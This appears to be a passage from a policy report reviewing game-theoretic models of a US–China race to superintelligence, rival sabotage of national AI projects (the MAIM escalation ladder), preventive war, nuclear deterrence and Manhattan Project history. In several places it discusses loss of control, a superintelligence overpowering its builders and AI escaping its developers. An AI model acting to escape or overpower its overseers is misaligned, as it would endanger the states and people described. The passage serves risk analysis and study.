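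Two of their extensions matter for national projects. In the basic model, only the winner deploys a dangerous system, but a losing government might well finish its own. The first extension therefore lets the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer. The second extension covers states that are less concerned about disasters, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect of autocracies. A democracy facing such a rival chooses a lower safety level than it would against another democracy.

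### When a safety advance backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states developing a risky technology. The states move up through three levels of knowledge, with some chance of advancing in each period, and the technology is safe at the top level. At any point a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

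In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. If the risk is between 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, there is one in which the leader waits as well. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because two states that would otherwise have waited would both deploy. The researchers call this risk compensation.

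One worry is that a partly successful alignment method might convince a government that its AI system was safe enough to deploy, which could offset the gain in safety. This effect ends once the technology is safe enough that both states would deploy it anyway. After that, each further improvement lowers the risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety advances are more likely to reduce the risk between them.

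Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what the formula Δ/e implies. In their model, the danger comes from a capable laggard with a strong aversion to losing. It could win by deploying at once, but it does not yet understand what it is deploying. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. A laggard that is hopelessly behind gives up. The two models disagree because catching up brings new understanding in Stafford and colleagues' model but not in the other. If building more capable AI also teaches a project how to control AI, a close race may be safer.

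*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for the idea of a frustrated laggard, who develops AI less safely after falling behind. However, the finding about race position came from exploratory analysis, and players in the experiment faced individual risks rather than a shared disaster.

A leader might be able to persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain. In the model, when the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

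### The choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models the race as a single choice by each of two countries between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the harm from misuse, war between great powers and loss of control.

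A country's expected payoffs are:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching the other and both would prefer that neither accelerate.

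For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c = 1, both countries accelerate and end up with 5 each, although they could have had 6 each by both holding back. If c = 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by holding back and 5 by accelerating, but a country whose rival accelerates gets 1 by holding back and 3 by accelerating. A higher cost therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, because each country still needs a reason to believe that the other will hold back.

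The RAND researchers also spread the race over many rounds. Let p be the chance that a round passes without anyone building AGI, and let r be how much more a country earns from ordinary AI in such a round when both keep to baseline than when it accelerates alone. If each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r.

In the example with c = 1, the bracket equals 1, so r must exceed about 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 1 if p = 0.5. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI appears closer, which is when it would be most useful.

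*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is more pessimistic. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have yet to choose, while Tan considers a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. A state then bears the cost of catastrophe whether it waits or deploys, just as c appears in both entries of the right-hand column above, so the cost cancels out of its decision, however large it is. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because states have more to lose but behave as before. On this view, even a serious accident would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain.

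Tan proposes to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and to share the winner's prize. Liability seems much better suited to companies than to states, because no court can make a great power pay damages.

Tan's result depends on the premise that a state cannot reduce the chance of catastrophe by holding back. If its restraint makes a safe outcome even somewhat more likely, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

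### Four possible worlds

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, restraint does make a safe outcome more likely. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. A state that pauses can still get there first, but its odds are worse if the other races. The model has four inputs:

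- Δ, the capability gap between the two states.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − W.
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
- σ (sigma), technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers.

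With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, the formulas in their appendix give the frontrunner a 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), or 73 percent, chance of winning if both states do the same thing, and the laggard a 27 percent chance. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by exp(0.15/σ), or about 4.5, so a laggard that races alone raises its chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent.

If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's expected payoff from pausing too is 0.27. If the laggard races instead, it has a 62 percent chance of winning, and a win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. The two options are equal when C is about 2.8, and the laggard prefers to pause when C is higher.

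The frontrunner's decision is hardest when the laggard is racing. Pausing would cut the frontrunner's chance of winning from 73 to 38 percent. But any win of its own would then be safe, so the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 15 to about 9 percent. Pausing is worthwhile for the frontrunner only if C is above about 4.3.

These two thresholds separate three of the paper's four "worlds". When C is below 2.8, both states race (Preemption). When C is between 2.8 and 4.3, pausing together and racing together are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects the other to do (Trust). When C is above 4.3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard follows, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome (Safe Harmony).

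The remaining world, Subversion, requires a wider lead. If Δ = 0.3, the frontrunner wins 95 percent of the time when both states pause, and it has no reason to race at any value of C. The laggard still races until C reaches about 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 3 percent, because the laggard, the only side racing, usually loses.

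A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7 in the original case, the thresholds of 2.8 and 4.3 fall to about 1.7 and 2.7. Chessen and Martell's argument that AGI will not be a wonder weapon therefore matters in practice. Greater uncertainty also makes restraint easier. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 1.2 and 1.4.

With W = 1, complete defeat is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, so a C of 4.3 means catastrophe is 4.3 times as far below defeat as a safe win is above it. A government that believed uncontrolled superintelligence might kill its entire population would probably set C higher. So in this model rational rivals would not naturally race, at least if they accept a figure near 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and point to expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes.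 Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Restraint that has to last

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel, each player makes only one choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of safety research, and usually becomes more likely as the gap grows. If the risk is low, the developers race. If it is high, the leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or the rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.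 Their three ranges of risk closely resemble Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, and finding this pattern in a very different model is a reason to take it seriously.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a developer's newest system stays hidden for a fixed period, a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but in their model, teams choose once and never react to each other. Two states can hold each other to a pause only if each can see what the other is doing.

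Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long the leader in an AI race could pause for safety before a follower catches up. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A government with a modest lead may therefore have more time for a pause than the size of its lead suggests. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

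A joint pause becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows. In Gan's example, a state that secretly broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the frontier, but one that broke it two years later would need less than six. The other side would have less time to respond and would have to pay for closer monitoring, so the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

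Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules can raise the global risk. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but it slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage, when a follower that is still racing can catch up to the leader with very capable systems of its own.

### What changes when states replace companies

Most of these models would work equally well for companies, so whether state-led development makes a race safer depends on how it changes the models' inputs. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), provides a baseline in which three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of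 catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, so only the comparison between the race and the rule is informative.

In this model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all companies. This gives a quantitative argument for letting a government restrain domestic rivals, but the labs in the model have no foreign competitor.

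If China and the United States both took over their AI industries, the result would be close to a two-player race. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its sample for 2025, and American organisations 68. Having two racers instead of many should lower the risk, but rival states may be more hostile to each other than rival companies are.

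In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the effects of having fewer competitors and greater enmity can cancel out almost exactly. With μ = 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 percent for five companies with an enmity of 0.5 and 42 percent for two states with the same enmity. If the states have an enmity of 1, the chance rises back to 67 percent.

| Input | Likely change when states replace companies | Effect on the danger |
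|---|---|---|
| Number of racers | Falls, perhaps to two | Usually lowers it |
| Enmity | Rises if the states are military rivals | Raises it |
| Prize for winning | Rises if AI can decide wars; changes less if AI is a general-purpose technology | A larger prize raises it |
| Information about rivals | Falls, because national projects are more secret | Can lower it in a decisive one-off race; raises it where restraint depends on catching cheats |
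| Perceived cost of catastrophe | Rises if leaders weigh the loss of their whole population; falls if they focus on near-term threats | A higher cost favours restraint, except in Tan's model |

The small number of racers is the only factor that clearly favours state-led development. Enmity between states counts against it, as does the size of the prize if governments expect AI to decide wars. The effect of secrecy depends on whether the two states are trying to cooperate, because secrecy would weaken an agreement between them. Such an agreement might be easier to negotiate, however, because only two parties would have to sign.

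Some models leave out the possibility of catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as the ability of its own AI minus ψ (psi) times the ability of its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Under this definition, each country cuts alignment work to the minimum. Neither has any reason to slow down because the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the conclusion that states must race follows from how the paper defines security.

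### What the models assume

In nearly all of these models, precautions slow a project down. That is a reasonable simplification, but some alignment work also makes AI more useful, and a project would lose little speed by doing it. Most of the models end the race when one project succeeds, although in reality a losing state might continue. None of the models lets a state sabotage or attack a rival's project.

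The most important assumption in these models is that a state is a single rational actor that sees the risk correctly. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government guides its companies' choices, and that both governments agree on the risks and rewards. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country contains many smaller games. For example, an American president's party faces a presidential election every four years, and what helps it win may harm the country in the long run.

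A fairly small error about the risk can change the result. In the earlier case, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the laggard would pause alongside the frontrunner if C was above 2.8. If both governments mistakenly believe the risk is 5 percent, the laggard pauses only if C is above about 10, and the frontrunner pauses against a racing laggard only if C is above about 17. Two governments that put C at 6 would both pause if they knew the true risk, but they both race because they believe the lower figure.

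The pressures on security agencies mostly push governments to worry too little, so their errors are less likely to balance out than random ones. A leader who fears blame for falling behind more than blame for a shared disaster in effect uses a lower C, and halving C doubles both thresholds. The managers in Joseph and Poznansky's model, who prefer not to ask about a risky experiment, would never learn the true risk. A state run this way could race in conditions where every model except Tan's allows it to stop.

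## How rivals might respond to a national project

In most models of a race, a state that falls behind can speed up, slow down or give up. A real government could also steal the leading state's work, sabotage it or bomb its facilities. How far it would go depends on what its leaders think the other state is about to build.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the two assumptions the usual case for an American race to superintelligence depends on should expect a race to end badly. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, which would make coming second intolerable. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption.

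Superintelligence would have to arrive suddenly to give such an advantage. If AI improved armed forces gradually, rivals could keep up with projects of their own, or see the danger coming and interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear weapons, because no country fully dominates a state that can still destroy its cities. But a rival that expected both would have to act before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might launch a limited attack, with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not respond with all-out war.

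They see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and each weakens the case for racing:

- China might not have noticed that superintelligence matters. But then it is not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States might hide its project. But foreign intelligence agencies can watch power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
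- China might expect to win. It would then have no need to attack, but the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

The answer to the first objection is too quick. A government might race because it expects its rival to recognize the importance of advanced AI later, or because it wants to dominate. Katzke and Futerman exclude the second motive by assuming that states seek only security.

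Espionage makes the problem worse. If China can steal the project's research, it keeps pace with little effort and the United States loses its lead. Security tight enough to prevent the theft gives China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman point out that losing control of a system able to defeat every other army would threaten the survival of the state that built it, because the system could also defeat that state's army. This follows almost by definition. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that a sudden leap in ability makes it more likely, because methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. This second claim is plausible but less certain, since experts disagree about how hard such a system would be to control.

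Even a system that obeys its operators would be dangerous at home, because the few people in charge of it could overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. A race adds to this danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, with little time to design checks on the people who control it.

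### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game in RAND's model. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even poor monitoring would create enough trust to make restraint the better choice.

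Another of their examples is less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead unless something reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

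In this example, a government will accept the risk that China cheats only if that risk is no larger than the danger it sees in its own project. If it added a 20 percent chance of war or a coup to the 10 percent chance of losing control, it could accept almost a 30 percent chance that China would go ahead. Restraint therefore depends on leaders taking the dangers of their own project seriously, which officials who worry mainly about rivals may not do.

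Inspectors who see enough to check that a state is keeping its promises may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the economy does not depend on the technology. Most AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet rely on its product.

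Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in their essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections would expose too many military and economic secrets. They propose instead a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or special hardware. Katzke and Futerman could still be right about superintelligence if it were separate from commercial AI, but at present it would not be, because companies train their most capable models to sell them.

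### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to attack a national project, but they hope the threat will deter governments from starting one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they named after nuclear mutual assured destruction, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to disable its project.

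A rival would have a reason to act whether or not the project went well, because it would be in danger along with everyone else if the leading state lost control of its system, and at that state's mercy if it didn't. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. This would give outsiders some power to stop a careless state developer, which domestic oversight may fail to do.

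Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies read the project's messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly steal the model or spoil its training.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites with missiles or bombs.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

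Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not protect such a project. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They would rather keep projects vulnerable, with states agreeing not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. States would also make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was breaking the rules.

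Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombs are probably unnecessary, because training is so unpredictable that engineers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. But an attack that the victim does not notice can only delay a project, not deter it, because the victim learns nothing about what will happen if it tries again.

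Deciding when to attack would be even harder. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would clearly call for an attack. Rivals would watch each other with near paranoia, and a state might attack too early and start a needless war, or wait so long that its rival could block the attack.

Progress might be less gradual than Mazarr expects. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Spies might then recognise the critical moment, but their government would have very little time to decide what to do.

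The nuclear comparison is also flawed. Mazarr points out that mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. This threat could make a crisis more dangerous, because a state might mistake a power failure at a data centre for the start of an attack.

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's programmes, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and harden and disperse its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever the pace of progress, instead of trying to win the race or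 slow it down.

Proposals to protect AI projects from attack conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on rivals being able to sabotage each other's projects. Rivals have less temptation to start a war over a well-protected project, but they also have a harder time stopping it if its developers are reckless. Protection is the better choice if war is the greater danger, but leaving projects vulnerable may be better if the greater danger is that developers lose control of their AI.

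### Would anyone start a war over AI?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but not the risk that the weapon itself might take over.

Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive war is certain. Leaders have never seen a superintelligence and may well dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not work. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers'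 *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of *The Manhattan Trap*. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

War could also begin without a planned attack on an AI project. AI capabilities are harder for governments to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. A race could lead them to automate more of their nuclear decisions, leaving less time for people to correct mistakes. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

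*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, examines the chance of a deliberate attack. It considers how large and lasting a shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think a conflict is coming anyway. The abstract of another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

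The same study found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* focus on attacks by the laggard. But a leader that already has AGI has seen what it can do, while a laggard has to act on a forecast. The leader may also have better means of attack.

Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, then steal or copy the results and try to apply them better, rather than try to stop American progress. In that case, an attack would destroy something China hoped to use. This strategy makes sense only if China can tolerate coming second, so a Chinese government that expected whoever came first to gain a decisive strategic advantage would probably reject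 it.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

In his essay for the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon rejects the assumption that AI could give a state such an advantage over a nuclear power. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. A country that grew vastly richer through AI would be no better able to invade North Korea.

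To overcome nuclear deterrence, an AI-enabled state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could cheaply add decoys. A defence would have to stop more than missiles, because a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or hide them at sea.

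Fearon's argument is strong because the defender has many options, most of which do not need advanced AI. It is weaker on timing, because countermeasures take years to build and a sudden leap in AI could leave a state exposed for part of that period. Fearon admits that the effort to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers, including more nuclear arms racing.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons than gorillas would be at guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks no one can plan against a machine with unlimited powers. He adds that if such a machine were possible, racing to build it would still make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it.

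If Fearon is right, states have much less reason to race or to attack a state that does. Loss of control would still be a danger, because a system could escape its developers and do enormous harm without being able to disarm a nuclear power. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents.

### What a winner would do with its lead

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence would be decisive and dangerous, and concludes that the United States should get well ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could give up part of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. This fits the models in which a leader with a large lead can take more precautions.

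A large lead helps only if the rival accepts it. According to Katzke and Futerman, a rival that still expects to win may hold back from attacking, but then the leader has no time to spare. If the leader is far enough ahead to pause for months, the rival has more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner never explains how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, or how it would then make Beijing accept its terms. Aschenbrenner also assumes that a government with a lead would want to use it to work on safety.

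In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI is possible, have a good idea of how to build it, and start a crash programme. The United States could try to cripple that programme by hacking or air strikes, or it could share its own technology. It could also enjoy rapid growth until China caught up, but then its lead would have achieved very little.

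Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that the winner would negotiate from strength. But the winner would have little to threaten China with unless it was willing to attack, and that willingness would confirm the fears that make a race so dangerous. RAND's finding that a state with a monopoly is more likely to attack suggests that Gwern's question is more than rhetorical. A plan for a national project should cover what happens in the year after the project succeeds.

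The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. In the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, and AGI could then help leaders avoid mistakes, for example by simulating how an opponent would interpret a blockade.

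Kreps assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published tests and the scale of training. A secret national project would remove much of that openness, so her argument supports fast public development better than it supports a new Manhattan Project. She also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Many researchers now expect it within a decade, which would leave a shorter period of ambiguity for fast development to reduce. As Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection, speed also encourages developers to skip safety work, a problem that remains even when rivals understand each other better.

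### What leaders would have to believe

The RAND study found that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) infers that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, even though most people would think it crazy not to tell them.

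Leaders who believe that superintelligence would be powerful, but not that they could lose control of it, have a strong reason to race and little reason to stop. Mutual restraint becomes attractive if they believe both. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma requires leaders on both sides to hold both beliefs, since a government that saw no danger in its own project would not accept any chance that its rival might cheat.

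Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to go to war over it, but also more likely to underestimate the danger of rogue AI. If neither government believed in superintelligence, the two states would not race to build it, but companies might still do so without serious public supervision.

The danger could be greater if only one government believed that superintelligence was near. If Chinese leaders became convinced that American companies were close to building it, while American leaders saw only a profitable software industry, China might attack data centres that Washington considered ordinary private property. MAIM could not prevent this, because the United States would not know that it was doing anything provocative. If only the American government believed, it could race with little fear of attack until its behaviour revealed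 what it believed.

Fearon's argument depends less on any forecast, since he means it to cover everything from today's AI to superintelligence. But leaders still have to accept it. Mueller points out that a government that fears a disarming first strike may attack even if such a strike is impossible.

### Merging a country's labs

A national project could replace several competing companies with one programme. Competition between companies already appears to reduce safety work. According to Brundage, companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 their published reports typically described outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. He thinks better procedures explain some of the change. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

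A merger would end this competition at home. Combining chips and researchers might also increase the project's lead over China, giving it more time to work on safety.

Merging AI companies into a national project could worsen the security dilemma, because a guarded site with most of the country's chips looks more threatening to rivals than several companies selling AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would easily find such a site and that China would respond before the project succeeded.

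One large site would also be easier to attack. Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets applies to a dispersed industry, and Katzke and Futerman warn that centralising a project for security makes it more vulnerable to a single strike. China would then have a stronger reason to attack and a better chance of success. The project could reduce this danger by spreading its work across many hardened data centres, as the RAND study on preventive attack recommends, but it would then have more sites to guard against spies.

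Secrecy would make the project harder for rivals to interpret. Companies publish test results and release products to attract customers, and foreign governments can learn from both. A merged project might do neither, which would prolong the ambiguity that worries Kreps. Rivals might assume the project was further ahead than it was.

Merging companies' AI work into one national project could make an international agreement easier to check. Inspectors would find it easier to distinguish the most advanced work from ordinary commercial AI if one programme did all of that work and sold nothing. This is difficult while companies do both. However, the project would have to let foreign inspectors in, which its security officers would strongly resist.

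A government that took over its leading AI companies and merged them would show rivals that it thinks something extraordinary is near. If Chinese leaders had doubted this, the merger could change their minds and lead them to start a similar project. Rendall and colleagues already worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the benefit of fewer competitors and the harm of greater enmity could cancel out. In practice the benefit would come first, because competition at home would end soon after the merger, while a rival might need months or years to organise its response. A merger just before superintelligence would leave China the least time to build a competing project but also give it the most reason to attack. A secret merger would therefore probably make the international race more dangerous. If two governments each merged their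 own labs openly and admitted the other's inspectors, they could reduce competition at home and abroad, and the inspectors would have only one programme to watch in each country.

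## What earlier state weapons and computing programmes did

Governments have often rushed to build dangerous technologies because they feared that a rival was ahead. Enough of their records are now public to check whether officials were right about their rivals and whether programmes slowed when the threat shrank. How officials treated colleagues who objected also matters, because a state AI project would rely on its own staff to report warning signs.

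### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb started the Manhattan Project. The fear was reasonable in August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter by the physicist Leo Szilárd warning President Roosevelt of the danger, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the year before. But in mid-1942, about when the US Army took charge of the American work, German officials decided against a crash programme. American leaders had no proof of this until November 1944, when investigators travelling behind the Allied armies captured German scientific papers in Strasbourg. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the lessons for AI, compares this mistaken "atomic gap" with the "missile gap" of the 1950s.

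The project carried on regardless. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later said that its staff had never worked harder than in the three months after Germany surrendered. Many of them thought the continuing war with Japan was reason enough. Some officials were also thinking of the Soviet Union. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this about 40 years later and did not vouch for the exact words. If he understood Groves correctly, the project was already aimed at the Soviet Union well before Germany surrendered.

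Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project. According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Colleagues most often told Rotblat they stayed out of curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried that leaving would hurt their careers. In Rotblat's judgement, most scientists there had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

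When Rotblat was leaving, security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily refuted it, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

That secrecy may have kept scientists who had joined the project to beat Hitler from reconsidering their work once Germany was out of the race for a bomb. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote in *The "Franck Report"* (1945) that they had feared German progress "to the last day of the European war". By then investigators had known for about six months that there was no German bomb.

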